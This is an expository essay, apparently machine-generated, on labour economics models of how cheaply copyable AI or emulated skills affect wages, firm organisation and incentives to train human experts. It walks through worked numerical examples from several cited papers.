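# Wages and training incentives when expert skill can be copied at near-zero cost

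## What it means to copy a skill

Copying a skill means making a trained ability, or its product, available somewhere else without training another person. For most of history nobody could do this. A town that wanted a second surgeon had to attract one from elsewhere or wait years while a student learned the trade. Technology has made copying possible in stages. A record company can sell one evening's singing to a million households, a software firm can sell one accounting program to every shop in a country, and a developer can train an artificial intelligence (AI) model once to write code or translate contracts and then run thousands of identical copies. Economists are interested because skilled people's pay depends partly on how hard their skill is to reproduce, as does people's willingness to spend years or money learning it.

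The process always begins with a first copy: the first trained instance of the skill, human or machine, from which all further copies come.

### Why a person's skill is scarce

Training a person takes years, and the next person has to start from nothing. A trained person can also serve only one employer at a time. The economist Hendrik Houthakker attributed this limit to the brain in a 1956 passage quoted in *Cognitive Comparative Advantage and the Organization of Work* (Langlois, 2002). He wrote that someone may be capable of many activities but can perform only a few at once, because most of them need the same coordinating organ. Switching between activities also takes time, and practice makes the familiar ones easier, so people do better by sticking to one trade, which leaves even fewer people with any given skill.

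No one can sell a skill apart from the person who has it. A workshop can buy and resell a lathe, but it can only hire a machinist's hours. Much of what the machinist knows is also tacit knowledge, which its holder cannot fully put into words and others usually learn by working beside an expert. Manuals are of limited help because a reader generally needs some tacit knowledge to apply them to a real case. Ide (2026), in *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge*, builds an economic model on these facts. In the model, outsiders can see how productive an expert is, but only a novice who works alongside the expert can acquire the know-how behind the results. Lenders cannot repossess that know-how, so novices cannot use it as collateral, and those without savings pay for their training by accepting low wages.

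In Ide's model, a novice ends up exactly as skilled as the mentor, so in a sense people have always copied skills. But the copying takes one of the two periods in a working life, and an expert can train only a limited number of novices at once.

*Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024) traces how the scarcity of different factors of production (the land, labour and machinery used to make things) has affected pay over the long run. In agricultural economies, land was fixed while the number of workers could grow. Each extra worker on the same land added less than the one before, and population grew until the value of an extra worker's output fell to subsistence level. After industrialisation, producers could multiply machines, but the number of workers grew slowly. Labour became the bottleneck, and the amount each worker added rose greatly as output grew twenty-fold. The argument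 suggests that high pay goes to whichever input is hard to multiply, however useful the others are. But it concerns labour as a whole and doesn't settle what happens to one trade whose skill becomes easy to copy.

### Three costs, of which one is near zero

People often conflate three costs when they talk about skill that costs nothing to copy. The training cost is the cost of producing the skill the first time. The copying cost, the only one of the three that is close to zero, is the cost of making one more instance, which for an AI model means moving a file to another machine. The running cost is the cost of having one copy work for an hour, mainly for computing hardware and power.

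Write $T$ for the training cost, $k$ for the copying cost and $r$ for the running cost. If $n$ copies each work for $h$ hours, an hour of work costs on average

$$\frac{T}{nh} + \frac{k}{h} + r.$$

Suppose that training costs $10 million, running costs $2 an hour, copying costs nothing and each copy works for 10,000 hours. An hour of work then costs $1,002 with one copy, $3 with a thousand copies and a tenth of a cent over $2 with a million. It never falls below the $2 running cost. Human workers differ because each new person has to be trained, so adding workers does not reduce the training cost $T$ per person.

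*The Human-AI Substitution Principle* (2026) models when organisations replace people with AI. It treats the cost of AI as a fixed training cost spread over the number of deployments, plus an operating cost for each one. The model assumes this cost structure and does not derive it from a theory of how AI improves. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023), a review of arguments about AI and economic growth, uses the same reasoning but adds that users can deploy a trained system in many settings only if they have enough compute, the computing capacity that AI systems run on.

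A leading AI chip of 2023 cost about $30,000, according to that review, which allows another $30,000 for three years of energy. Together, that comes to roughly $2.30 for every hour of those three years. An hour of skilled work by a model may cost more or less than this, because a large model may occupy several chips and one chip may serve many users, but the running cost is not zero.

Developers can sometimes avoid training each new model in a skill by using more computing on every task. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) describes a way of turning records of expert work into a program that another AI model, the "student", follows with help from a small model called Granite. Producing the program took 3.0 × 10¹⁹ arithmetic operations of scoring by Granite, but this was done only once for all three students in the experiment. Each task then took between 4.7 and 9.8 times as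 much computing as it took the student unaided. Fine-tuning, which adjusts a model's internal settings by further training, left the amount of text the student processed per task roughly unchanged. However, the researchers had to repeat it for every student, using 1.6 to 6.4 × 10¹⁹ operations each time, including trial runs. So a skill that can be copied onto an identical model at almost no cost may need fresh training before a different model can use it.

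At the 2023 chip prices above, 3.0 × 10¹⁹ operations would cost about fifteen dollars. This covers transferring the skill into a program, but not the cost of producing the expert.

### Copying the output and copying the ability

A printed table of logarithms gives its reader the results of skilled calculation without the skill. Around the end of the eighteenth century, the French mathematician Prony came across Adam Smith's *Wealth of Nations* and divided up the labour of calculating such tables, much as Smith's pin-makers divided theirs. Charles Babbage told this story a few decades later. As Langlois recounts, Babbage thought that a machine might take over some of the intellectual work itself, and had in mind the "analytical engine", which was never finished. A completed engine would have copied an ability rather than just an output, as a table does, because it could have worked out values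 that nobody had tabulated.

Copying a person's skill affects them much more than copying their work. A pianist whose recordings sell everywhere may lose some concert bookings, but anyone who wants a new piece performed still needs a pianist. A machine that could play any requested piece as well as the pianist does would compete for that work too.

The two kinds of copying also became cheap at different times. *When Digitalization Transforms Itself* (2026), a paper on AI and software production, argues that the cost of storing and copying information fell first, followed by the cost of executing standardised processes, and then the cost of coordination and prediction. It says AI agents are now lowering the cost of "cognitive synthesis", the production of new designs, code, decisions or plans from a goal and some background knowledge.

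Ordinary software falls partly on each side of the line between copying an output and copying a skill. A tax program is its programmers' output, and copying it does not copy their ability to write another. But the program also does part of a tax preparer's job anew for each client, within limits the programmers set in advance. Most of the historical record, from music sales to software licences, concerns copies of a maker's output. It is good evidence of how markets behave when the first unit is expensive to produce and the next costs almost nothing, but much weaker evidence of what happens when the maker's ability to produce the next work is also for sale.

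### From recordings to brain emulation

Sound recordings came first, and factories later used recordings of movement. A 1984 essay on robots and capitalism from Verso Books describes a press photograph common at the time, in which a highly skilled spray painter guides a robot's arm through a complicated job. The robot could then repeat those exact movements endlessly. The essay says the worker who taught the robot was almost certainly among the most experienced or efficient in that part of the factory. The robot had recorded only one performance, so the factory would have needed the painter again for a car door of a different shape.

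Software came next, and Herbert Simon, an economist and a founder of AI research, suggested early on that a program might count as an economic input in its own right. The title of his 1960s essay, "Programs as Factors of Production", puts programs in the same category as land, labour and machinery. In a 1960 essay that Langlois discusses at length, Simon had already asked what people would still do better than machines. His answer was solving problems flexibly, using their senses and hands flexibly, and moving over rough ground on legs. By 1983, Creative Computing magazine reported, Simon was describing AI as a way to make computers more productive by bringing them into every domain where people think.

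Expert systems, the commercial AI of the 1980s, were programs built from rules that engineers drew from interviews with specialists in fields such as medical diagnosis. They could handle a case the specialist had never seen if the rules covered it, but they did not capture what the specialist could not put into words.

Current AI models partly avoid this difficulty by learning from examples of experts' work, so they may pick up some tacit knowledge without anyone having to state it. They can also do a much wider range of tasks than earlier systems. *AI and the Economy* (2026) lists data analysis, customer service, translation, software development and document review among the tasks that AI systems now perform in part or in full. Langlois argued in 2002 that it would continue to make economic sense to build machines that did one well-defined thing, but that forecast has held up poorly for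 desk work.

Some AI systems acquire a skill without human examples. DeepMind's AlphaZero reached superhuman strength at chess in 2017 by playing against itself, given only the rules. In such cases no expert supplied the first copy of the skill, so none has grounds to ask for payment.

The last form is a brain emulation, a hypothetical working computer model of a particular person's brain. The economist Robin Hanson has written about the economics of emulations since the 1990s. In *If Uploads Come First* (1994), he observed that copies of such a mind could start work at once, without an upbringing or professional training.

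Simon's question about how to classify the program remains open. *Evolving the Productivity Equation* (2025) proposes that "digital labor" might count as a factor of production separate from both capital and human labour, partly because it scales so easily and loses its value so fast. *Hardware and software* (2024) instead groups muscles with machines, because they perform physical actions, and brains with programs, because they supply the instructions. Competition then occurs within each group. This second scheme is more useful for questions about pay because it identifies which human work competes with which technology.

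### Some terms from labour economics

A substitute does the work in a worker's place, and a complement makes the worker's skill more valuable. For example, a dishwasher substitutes for a person washing dishes by hand, while a good oven complements a baker. People can also be substitutes or complements for each other. Two craftsmen who each make whole pins are rivals, but if one draws the wire and the other sharpens the points, each needs the other. A single technology can be both. Hanson notes in *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence* that machines complement people by getting better at the jobs machines already do, and substitute for people by taking over new ones.

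A general skill is worth as much to other employers as to the one that paid for the training. Driving a lorry is a general skill, unlike knowing how one warehouse's stock system works. An employer who pays for a driving course may therefore lose the new driver to a competitor.

An outside option is what a worker or a firm would get if the two failed to agree. Suppose a cook has a standing offer of $25 an hour elsewhere, and the restaurant's next-best choice is an equally good cook at $32. The cook and the restaurant will settle on a wage between $25 and $32. If a supplier then offers ready-made meals that would serve the restaurant just as well for the equivalent of $27 an hour, the most the cook can hold out for drops from $32 to $27. This happens even if the cook is as skilled as before and the restaurant never buys a meal. The availability of a copied skill can lower a worker's pay in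 the same way.

Economists define rent as income above what is needed to keep a worker or an asset in its present use. An electrician who earns $50 an hour but would stay in the trade for as little as $30 receives $20 an hour in rent. But part of that $20 pays for the four years the electrician spent qualifying. Once qualified, the electrician would keep working at $31, but hardly anyone who expected to earn $31 would have started the training. Cheap copies of the skill could therefore take away the rent and end the supply of new electricians, even if every current electrician stayed at work.

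Once a skill can be copied, the first question is whether its holders' pay falls towards the running cost of a copy, or holds up because the copies do only part of the job or make the rest of it more valuable. The second is who pays to train people or machines if the copies compete away the income that used to repay the training. The third is who keeps the value of the first copy, which may go to the expert whose work it came from, the employer who recorded that work, the developer who trained the model, or customers through lower prices.

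## Models of the wage a copied skill can earn

### Hanson's rule

The simplest forecast comes from Robin Hanson's work on brain emulations, which he calls "ems". In an interview for io9's *What will life be like when digital brains outnumber humans?*, Hanson gave a rule for the pay in any job that ems can do. Competition pushes the wage down until it covers only the hardware and power that one em uses, that em's share of a training bill split among all the copies, and "whatever extra payoff it takes to get two productive ems to compete". With the same symbols as in the earlier formula for the average cost of an hour's work, and $c$ for the extra payoff per hour, the wage is

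$$w = r + \frac{T}{nh} + c.$$

The first two terms are that average cost when copying is free.

In a hypothetical trade, training costs $400,000, a career lasts 40,000 hours and a copy costs $5 an hour to run. If only one worker is ever trained, the training adds $10 to the cost of each hour, and the wage has to reach $15 to cover both costs. With ten copies the training adds $1 an hour, and with a thousand it adds one cent. The wage is then $5.01, nearly all of which pays for hardware and power.

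The number of copies depends on how much work there is for them. A thousand full careers add up to 40 million hours. If customers want only 80,000 hours of a rare specialism, two copies can do all of it, and training still adds $5 an hour. Free copying therefore pushes pay close to the running cost in a large trade such as bookkeeping, but leaves it further above that cost in a tiny one.

The rule includes the extra payoff because a second seller must also pay for training. Suppose one firm already serves the whole 40-million-hour market and a rival considers spending $400,000 on training. If the two firms split the work, each spreads its training cost over 500 copies, and a price of $5.02 covers both firms' costs. But if the rival expects a price war ending at $5, it would not recover its $400,000, so it stays out unless it can expect an extra payoff. Hanson did not quantify this payoff.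 Until a rival appears, the first owner can charge far more than $5.01.

In 1994 Hanson had reached a similar result by asking what the copies would accept. He imagined a contract lawyer who exists as an upload, his word at the time for an em. The lawyer agrees to another copy if that copy could repay a loan for its hardware and still earn enough for a life worth living. Most uploads might refuse, but a handful who agreed would keep copying until the pay for contract law fell to about the lowest that any one of them would take. There would then be more contract lawyers than before, a large fraction of them copies of one person, and many of the earlier lawyers would be out of work. Hanson allowed for exceptions, since a family of copies might limit its numbers and charge more than the running cost, as software firms do, and copies who all think alike might do badly in creative trades.

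Nobody has to persuade an AI model that its copies' lives would be worth living, so for AI the running cost is the only floor on the wage. A person who offers the same service as a $5.01 copy can charge about $5.01, regardless of what that person needs to live on. This assumes that the copy does everything the person does and that factories can make plenty of cheap hardware.

### Pay as the value of the compute a worker saves

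Restrepo (2025), in *We Won’t be Missed*, also assumes that machines can do everything people do, but he treats compute as scarce. His model describes an economy with artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which he means the knowledge of how to do every kind of useful work with compute. The amount of work done on any task is

$$X = L + \frac{Q}{\alpha},$$

where $L$ is human labour, $Q$ is the compute assigned to the task, and $\alpha$ is the compute needed to match one unit of human labour. A task that nobody knows how to automate has an infinite $\alpha$. Restrepo assumes that $\alpha$ eventually becomes finite for every task, including physical ones, and that the total stock of compute grows without limit.

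He divides work into bottleneck and supplementary work. The economy cannot keep growing without more bottleneck work, such as producing food and energy. Supplementary work can stay at a fixed level while everything else grows, and his examples include hospitality and the arts. Machines must eventually do some of every bottleneck task, because a fixed number of people could not keep pace with the rest of the economy. People may keep doing the same tasks alongside them.

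A worker who does one unit of a task then frees $\alpha$ units of compute for use somewhere else. The most useful place for the worker is the task with the highest $\alpha$ among those the worker can do, and Restrepo calls that highest value the compute-equivalent units, or CEU, of the skill. He also assumes constant returns to scale, which means that doubling every input doubles output. Once machines can do all the bottleneck work, each extra unit of compute therefore adds the same amount of output, $A$, however much compute there already is. Employers compete for workers, so the wage settles at

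$$W = A \times \text{CEU}.$$

Suppose that a unit of compute adds $5 of output an hour and that four units can replace a worker. The worker then earns $20 an hour. An economy with 100 such workers and 600 units of compute has the equivalent of 1,000 units, so it produces $5,000 an hour, of which wages make up $2,000, or 40%. If compute grows to 99,600 units, output rises to $500,000 an hour and each worker still earns $20, but wages fall to 0.4% of output.

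Pay does not fall to zero in this model, because the four units of compute could earn $20 elsewhere, and an employer who uses them to replace the worker gives up that $20. Labour's share of income does tend to zero. Restrepo estimates that a human brain performs at most about 10¹⁸ operations a second, and that all the world's computers might in the very long run perform 10⁵⁴. Ten billion people at that maximum would add 10²⁸, a negligible fraction of the computers' total.

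People may always do supplementary work, but it does not pay better. If its wage rose above $A$ times the compute needed to automate it, employers would automate it. Restrepo explains that such work stays human because so many people can already do it, and their pay is so low, that using scarce compute on it would be a waste.

Hanson and Restrepo both tie the wage to the cost of computing. In Hanson's account, that cost can keep falling as hardware gets cheaper to make, but in Restrepo's it stops at $A$ because there is always another equally valuable job for the next unit of compute.

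Restrepo also argues that workers as a group earn more with AGI than they did before any automation. If a small cross-section of the workforce moved to a zone without AI and produced things the old way, its members would earn as much as they used to. If they had been earning less in the AGI economy, the move would raise total output, which is impossible in a competitive economy that already uses its resources as well as it can. Total wages must therefore be at least as high as before. Restrepo acknowledges that the argument fails if the people in the zone need land or energy and have to outbid the AGI economy for it. The argument also applies only to total wages, so people with a particular skill may still lose.

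### Objections, and the case of physical work

In *Discussion*, a response to Restrepo's conference chapter, Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) doubt the assumption of constant returns. Growth may run into shortages of things that neither labour nor compute can make, such as rare earth minerals. People also change what they buy as they get richer, reach a point where they want no more of some goods, and value others because their neighbours lack them. These limits matter for pay because the wage floor depends on $A$. If the millionth unit of compute adds less of what people want than the thousandth did, $A$ keeps falling and wages fall with it.

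They also point out that no amount of compute can replace humans in some work, such as sport, which people watch for human struggle and achievement. Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, model this possibility with "nostalgic jobs", such as priest and judge, which a society keeps for humans even though machines could do them. With enough of these jobs, labour stays scarce and wages can keep growing after full automation becomes technically possible.

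Another objection is that Restrepo takes the growth of compute as given. Thompson and colleagues cite figures showing that ordinary microprocessors' performance per dollar improved by 48% a year between 1994 and 2004 but by only 8% a year between 2008 and 2013. AI chips have kept improving quickly for longer, but they face the same physical limits. If the stock of compute levelled off, labour's share of income would stop falling too.

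Bara (2025) works out a version of this in *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model*. Moravec's paradox is the observation that things people find effortless, such as walking or picking up a cup, often need far more computing than things they find hard, such as algebra. Restrepo's $\alpha$ already differs from task to task, although Bara presents his note as relaxing an assumption that every task costs the same to automate. Bara's actual change is to let $\alpha$ be infinite for some essential physical work, or to let total compute stop growing. In either case, people permanently keep part of the economy's income.

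His numerical example has one cognitive task and one physical task, each accounting for half the value of output. Matching an hour of human work takes 10¹⁴ operations for the cognitive task and 10²¹ for the physical one. Humans supply a billion hours of labour a year, and compute starts at 10²² operations a year and grows by about 22% annually. Machines take over the cognitive task by year 11.5 and begin to take on the physical one in year 92. In between, labour receives half of all income. Bara puts labour's share at zero by year 100, which is too early. Restrepo's formula gives about 17% in that year, and the share does not drop below 1% until about year 115.

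In this example, the hourly wage hardly moves while machines are taking over the cognitive task, because people shift to physical work. From year 11.5 to year 92, the wage rises roughly 3,000-fold. Cognitive output becomes abundant over those 80 years, but it is useless without physical work, and there are still only a billion hours of that. The AI copies complement the people who do what the copies cannot. After year 92 the wage stops rising because employers can now use compute for the physical task as well.

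The ending could be much more abrupt. Suppose nobody knows how to automate physical work until year 60, when engineers find a method that takes 10¹⁷ operations per hour of human work. The wage, by then about 128 times its pre-AI level, immediately falls by three-quarters, to about 32 times that level. This matches Restrepo's prediction that when a lack of know-how limits automation, pay for a skill drops suddenly once its last protected task becomes automatable, because people with that skill have no other task to move to. When a shortage of compute is the limit, pay adjusts gradually.

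The same example settles a disagreement about whether workers gain, because the answer depends on the starting point. Thompson and colleagues doubt that workers would benefit from moving from today's partly automated economy to a fully automated one, even if they would be better off than with no automation at all. In the example, workers end up far richer than before AI but far poorer than the day before the discovery.

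Korinek and Suh also start from a partly automated economy, and they find that wages collapse at full automation. In their model, automation raises productivity, which lifts pay, but it also displaces workers, which lowers pay. Investment in more machines then makes labour scarce again and lifts pay. If automation outpaces investment, wages can collapse even while some tasks still need people, because there are too many workers for those tasks. Wages can recover later if enough hard tasks remain and investors add enough machines.

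### Fourteen workers and a cheap copy

Restrepo's model has no firms. Imas, Koh and Legg (2026) focus on firms in *Organizing Intelligence*, since most people work in teams. They stress that human skills are in fixed supply, whereas anyone can add another copy of an AI for the price of the compute. Scarcity can therefore let people earn a rent on their skill that an AI anyone can copy cannot earn.

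Their example has six coders, six writers and two coordinators. A coder scores 9 at coding and 1 at writing, and a writer the reverse. Coordinators score 1 at both, but they help others work together, and score 0.97 for coordination against 0.75 for everyone else. Output per person in a firm of $m$ members is

$$\frac{F}{m} = C \times e^{1.75m/(1+m)} \times (1+m)^{y-1}.$$

$C$ is the team's competence, an average of its coding and writing scores that falls sharply if either score is low. The middle factor is the gain from dividing up the work, which levels off as the firm grows. The last factor is the loss from having to keep everyone coordinated, where $y$ is the team's average coordination score. If $y$ is below 1, the firm has a best size of $1.75/(1-y) - 1$, which is six people for coders and writers.

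A coder working alone has a competence of only 1.8 because nobody does the writing. Six coders in one firm, selling their output at 0.30 a unit, earn 1.49 each. When writers join, mixed teams average 5 on both scores and have a competence of 5, and everyone's pay rises to 4.13, although the coders are no better at coding. When coordinators join too, coders and writers earn 4.15 and coordinators earn 2.41. Anyone who stays out of the industry gets 0.25.

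Now a general-purpose AI becomes available at a cost of 1 per copy. It is about as competent and as good at coordinating as the average of the fourteen people when each is scored alone. Firms made up of seven copies produce 4.95 units per copy, so a unit costs them 0.202. Because anyone can set up another such firm, the price of output falls from 0.30 to 0.202. Pay falls to 2.90 for the coders and writers and to 1.30 for the coordinators. These pay cuts would not show up in unemployment figures, because all fourteen people still have jobs. A balanced human team produces almost 14 units per person and remains well worth employing.

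Most of this loss comes from the price of output, which falls by 33%. Specialists' pay falls by 30% and coordinators' by 46%. As in Restrepo's model, the specialists' new wage also equals the value of the compute they save, because a firm of AI copies that hires one more coder can drop 2.9 copies and produce just as much.

The size of the loss depends on what people spend their wages on. Imas and colleagues measure pay in units of the cost of running one AI copy. A specialist's wage buys 13.8 units of the industry's own product before AI and 14.4 afterwards, so a specialist who wanted only software and documents would be slightly better off. A coordinator's wage would buy 6.4 units, down from 8.0. Specialists are poorer only when they buy things whose prices have not fallen, which in practice would include rent and food.

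The authors repeat the exercise for more capable AI.

| AI available | Coders and writers | Coordinators | People employed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.15 | 2.41 | 14 |
| About as good as the average person | 2.90 | 1.30 | 14 |
| Better than anyone at coding and writing | 0.39 | 0.48 | 14 |
| Average at tasks, but coordinates well at any scale | 0.41 | 0.25 | 13 |
| Better at tasks and coordinates well at any scale | 0.27 | 0.25 | 12 |

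When AI is better than anyone at the tasks themselves, coordinators out-earn specialists. Of the 0.48 they earn, only 0.08 is for coding and writing. The rest is for getting highly productive copies to work together, which the AI still does badly. Once the AI coordinates well at any scale, coordinators lose that advantage and some or all of them lose their jobs. The order in which AI acquires skills therefore determines whose pay holds up longest. The numbers are invented, and the authors describe their scenarios as consequences of the model's assumptions, not forecasts.

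### When firms reorganise

Imas and colleagues split a change in someone's pay into two parts. The technology effect is how much pay would change if AI improved but every firm kept the same people and machines. The reorganisation effect comes from firms changing their size and mix of workers in response.

An AI that gets better at coordinating narrows a person's lead over it, which lowers the person's pay, but it also makes larger firms workable, which raises the value of the remaining lead. In the model, the value of a given lead in coordination grows with the logarithm of one plus the firm's size. A person who scores 0.2 higher than the AI contributes about 0.4 times the cost of a copy through coordination in a firm of seven copies, and about 0.9 times in a firm of a hundred.

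In one worked case, coordinators score 1.5 and the AI's coordination score rises from 0.95 to 1.02 while its task skills also improve. The coordinators' pay would fall throughout if firms stayed as they were, but because firms reorganise and grow, it rises at first and falls only later. This case is unusually favourable to that initial rise because the coordinators' lead over the AI starts very large and shrinks only from 0.55 to 0.48. In the fourteen-worker example, a coordinator's lead is only about 0.19, and better AI coordination soon eliminates it.

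Reorganisation can also hurt specialists, and quickly. In another version of the example, people can earn 1 outside the industry, and the AI scores 4 at both tasks while its coordination gradually improves. All twelve specialists have work until the AI's coordination score reaches about 0.85. A small improvement then makes firms made up only of AI copies cheaper than human ones, so every human firm closes and all twelve specialists lose their jobs. If people work in mixed firms instead, employers in the same model reduce the number of people gradually.

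### Copies as assistants and copies as rivals

A copied skill can also raise the pay of people who use it. Ide and Talamàs (2025) examine this in *Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy*. They model firms as knowledge hierarchies, in which less knowledgeable workers handle routine cases and pass difficult ones to an expert.

Each person has a level of knowledge $z$ between 0 and 1, which is the fraction of problems the person can solve alone. A worker who gets stuck can ask an expert, and each request takes up a fraction $h$ of the time that a whole job takes. One expert can therefore support

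$$n = \frac{1}{h(1-z)}$$

workers with knowledge $z$. If $h$ is one half and the workers can solve half of their problems, an expert can support four of them. Better workers ask less often, so the best experts team up with the best workers.

Ide and Talamàs then add AI agents, all with the same level of knowledge, and compare two types. An autonomous AI can do jobs by itself as well as advise, while a non-autonomous AI can only advise. In both cases there is more than enough compute for everyone who wants to work with an agent.

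The table shows the wages their model implies for the least and the most knowledgeable person when $h$ is one half and knowledge is spread evenly across the population, as in the paper's illustrations. A wage of 1 is the value of one solved problem.

| AI available | Least knowledgeable person (0) | Most knowledgeable person (1) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.36 | 1.58 |
| Solves 42.5% of problems, advice only | 0.43 | 1.56 |
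| Solves 42.5% of problems, autonomous | 0.27 | 2.00 |
| Solves 85% of problems, advice only | 0.85 | 1.24 |
| Solves 85% of problems, autonomous | 0.43 | 2.00 |

The least knowledgeable person earns the most when the AI can give advice but cannot work alone. Some compute is then idle, so advice is free. A person who knows nothing can take every problem to the stronger AI, solve 85% of them and keep 0.85. If the same AI can work alone, each agent could earn 0.85 on its own, so the people it advises must together pay it that much. An agent has time to advise two people who know nothing, so each pays 0.425 and keeps 0.425.

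The order is reversed for the top expert, because an advice-only AI competes with experts for the job of advising, while an autonomous AI provides agents for them to support. If the agents solve 85% of their problems on their own, one expert can help thirteen and a third of them with the rest. Each agent costs 0.85 and produces 1 with the expert's help, so the expert earns 0.15 per agent, or 2.00 in total.

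Autonomous AI always lowers the wage of the person whose knowledge exactly matches its own. In this example, someone who can solve 85% of problems earns about 1.00 before AI. Afterwards that person earns 0.85, because they are interchangeable with a copy that rents for that amount. People with more or less knowledge can gain at this person's expense, but those with the least gain only if the AI is good enough. They lose with the weaker autonomous AI because the best human experts switch to supervising machines, which leaves them with worse advisers.

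Ide and Talamàs find that even the most knowledgeable people lose if the AI can solve every problem, because its agents no longer need anyone's help. They place most AI products of early 2025 somewhere between AI that can only assist people and AI that can work alone. A legal tool, for instance, might review documents without supervision but could not argue a case in court. Beginners in a trade may therefore catch up at first, and its leading experts may pull away later as the same tool becomes able to work alone.

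### Why the forecasts differ

The models disagree most about how completely a copy replaces a person. Hanson assumes that copies can do the whole job, so pay falls to the cost of running one. In Bara's example, copies replace people in half of what the economy needs, and pay for the other half rises sharply. Ide and Talamàs let copies match some people exactly and fall short of others, so the outcome depends on where a person stands relative to the AI. Imas and colleagues add that testing an AI against one person at a time is a poor way to tell which case applies. Their coders and writers each look about as competent as the average AI when scored alone, but a team of them produces nearly three times as much per member.

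The models also make different assumptions about the supply of compute, a shortage of which protects workers' wages. In the $5.01 trade, doubling hardware and power costs would raise the wage to $10.01. Korinek and Suh expect compute to earn very high returns at first, possibly for a long time, and then the same returns as other capital once investors have built enough of it. People whose skills can be copied might therefore keep their pay for some years while data centres are in short supply, then lose that protection even if AI improves no further.

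Finally, the forecasts depend on how much more of the work customers want when it gets cheaper. Ide and Talamàs fix the value of a solved problem at 1 and assume that there are always more problems to solve. If there were more compute than problems, they find, everyone less knowledgeable than the AI would be out of work. Even a moderate fall in price would change their results. If solved problems lost a third of their value, as output does in the fourteen-worker example, the top expert would earn 1.35 in money instead of 2.00, which is less than the 1.58 the expert earned before AI.

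Wages for the work that software can't copy can depend heavily on how much more customers buy when the price falls. Suppose a contract costs $1,000, with $800 for drafting and $200 for negotiating, and copied software cuts the drafting cost to $10. The price can then fall to $210. If customers order five times as many contracts, they need five times as many hours of negotiation, and negotiators' pay rises until more people learn to negotiate. If customers order hardly any more than before, negotiators get almost no extra work, and the lawyers who used to draft will also be looking for negotiating jobs.

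## Models of training: who pays for the next human expert

More people will learn to negotiate contracts only if someone pays to train them. The economist Gary Becker explained in the 1960s why law firms might refuse to pay, even though they need negotiators. Negotiating is a general skill, so it is also valuable to other firms. Suppose a firm spends $60,000 on training that raises the value of a lawyer's work from $50,000 to $80,000 a year. A rival that spent nothing on the training can offer the lawyer up to $80,000 a year. The first firm has to match that offer to keep the lawyer, so it keeps none of the extra $30,000 a year that was supposed to repay the $60,000.

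In Becker's account, workers can still have good reason to pay for general training themselves. The lawyer gets the whole $30,000 rise and, even without savings, can pay for the training by accepting a wage below the value of the work. Two years at $20,000 instead of $50,000 would cover the cost. Professional firms still rely on this apprenticeship bargain. In Silicon Continent's *The AI Becker problem*, the economist Luis Garicano notes that a law firm can bill a first-year associate's contract review at $400 to $600 an hour, which covers the associate's salary and gives the firm an immediate return on its teaching.

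AI can now do much of that contract review. In Becker's model, firms are reluctant to pay for training because a rival might hire the worker once trained. Garicano worries that firms will now be reluctant because beginners no longer produce anything useful while they learn.

### Why some employers pay anyway

Employers do sometimes pay for general training. In the late 1990s, Daron Acemoglu and Jörn-Steffen Pischke explained this by dropping the assumption that employers compete perfectly for trained workers. Garicano and Rayo (2013), in *Relational Knowledge Transfers*, mention two imperfections from this research. Employers may not compete enough to bid wages all the way up, and other employers may not know who has had the training.

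Suppose the law firm's untrained lawyer produces $50,000 a year and earns $45,000, which leaves the firm $5,000. After training, the lawyer produces $80,000, but rivals can't tell how good the training was and offer only $65,000. The firm matches that offer and keeps $15,000. The extra $10,000 a year repays the $60,000 in six years, ignoring interest, if the lawyer stays that long.

Cheap copies of the skill could undo this arrangement even if they never replaced the lawyer. If they cut the price of the lawyer's work to $70,000 while rivals still offered the lawyer $65,000, the firm would again keep only $5,000, and the training would earn it nothing. The wage might eventually fall too, but the firm recovers the cost of training from the gap between output and wage, and it has no reason to expect that gap to last when it can't predict what copies will cost in six years.

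### Paying with work

Garicano and Rayo set these imperfections aside and ask how a trainee with no savings and no way to borrow could still buy a general skill. In their model, the expert can teach at any speed, the trainee can leave at any moment with everything learned so far, and nobody can enforce a promise to pay later. If the expert taught everything at once, the trainee would leave right away, so the expert teaches a little at a time and takes whatever the trainee produces while waiting to learn more.

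Write $Y$ for the yearly output of a fully trained person, $y$ for the trainee's output now, $D$ for the years of training still to come and $i$ for the interest rate. Careers in the model never end, so leaving now is worth $y/i$. Staying means earning nothing for $D$ years and $Y$ a year from then on, which is worth $e^{-iD}Y/i$ today. The expert does best by keeping the trainee only just willing to stay, so

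$$y = e^{-iD}\,Y.$$

As the remaining years run down, the trainee's output grows at the interest rate. That growth exactly offsets the discount on later income, so every year of training is worth the same to the expert, looking ahead from the first day. If $D$ is now the full length of the training, the expert's total profit is

$$D\,e^{-iD}\,Y.$$

An additional year brings in one more payment, but it makes all the payments smaller, because the trainee must start out knowing less. The two effects balance at $D = 1/i$. Anything that grows at a continuous rate of 10% for ten years, or 5% for twenty, ends up $e$ (about 2.718) times as large. So the trainee starts at $1/e$ of full output, or about 37%, whatever the interest rate. The expert gives away that much knowledge at the start, because a trainee who knew nothing would produce nothing to pay with. In the version published as *Relational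 knowledge transfers* (2017), Garicano and Rayo call this the "1/e rule".

At 10% interest, an expert who can bring a trainee up to $200,000 a year will spread the training over ten years. The trainee starts at about $73,600 a year. The expert's profit is worth $736,000 at the outset, compared with $607,000 for five years of training and $541,000 for twenty.

If the expert taught everything at once, the trainee's career would be worth $2 million. With ten years of training, the expert and the trainee each get $736,000, and the remaining $528,000 is lost because the trainee spends a decade knowing less than they could. The problem is worse when the two are more patient, since at 5% interest the training lasts twenty years.

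Few trainees work for nothing. Fudenberg and Rayo (2017), in *Training and Effort Dynamics in Apprenticeship*, allow for a subsistence wage by counting only pay above it. They also let the expert set how hard the trainee works, though the trainee is free to leave. They find that trainees work harder and train longer than is efficient. Some of the work can be menial, such as making photocopies, which teaches a future lawyer nothing but compensates the expert for teaching. Training still lasts $1/i$ years if the expert demands too much only of the menial work, but it is shorter if the expert also overworks the trainee at skilled tasks.

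Hospitals fit this description fairly well. Fudenberg and Rayo cite a 1992 study in which trainee surgeons averaged 98 hours a week in hospital, about 20 of them on menial tasks. Adam Smith complained about seven-year apprenticeships for much the same reason, that people who could not give the master money gave him their time instead. But some economists think young professionals overwork to prove their ability, which they might do even if they had nothing left to learn.

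### Loans, bonds and time limits

The waste in this model arises only because the trainee cannot pay up front or make a binding promise. A loan would remove that waste. The trainee could borrow $736,000, pay the expert as much as the ten-year apprenticeship would have yielded, learn everything immediately and still come out $528,000 ahead.

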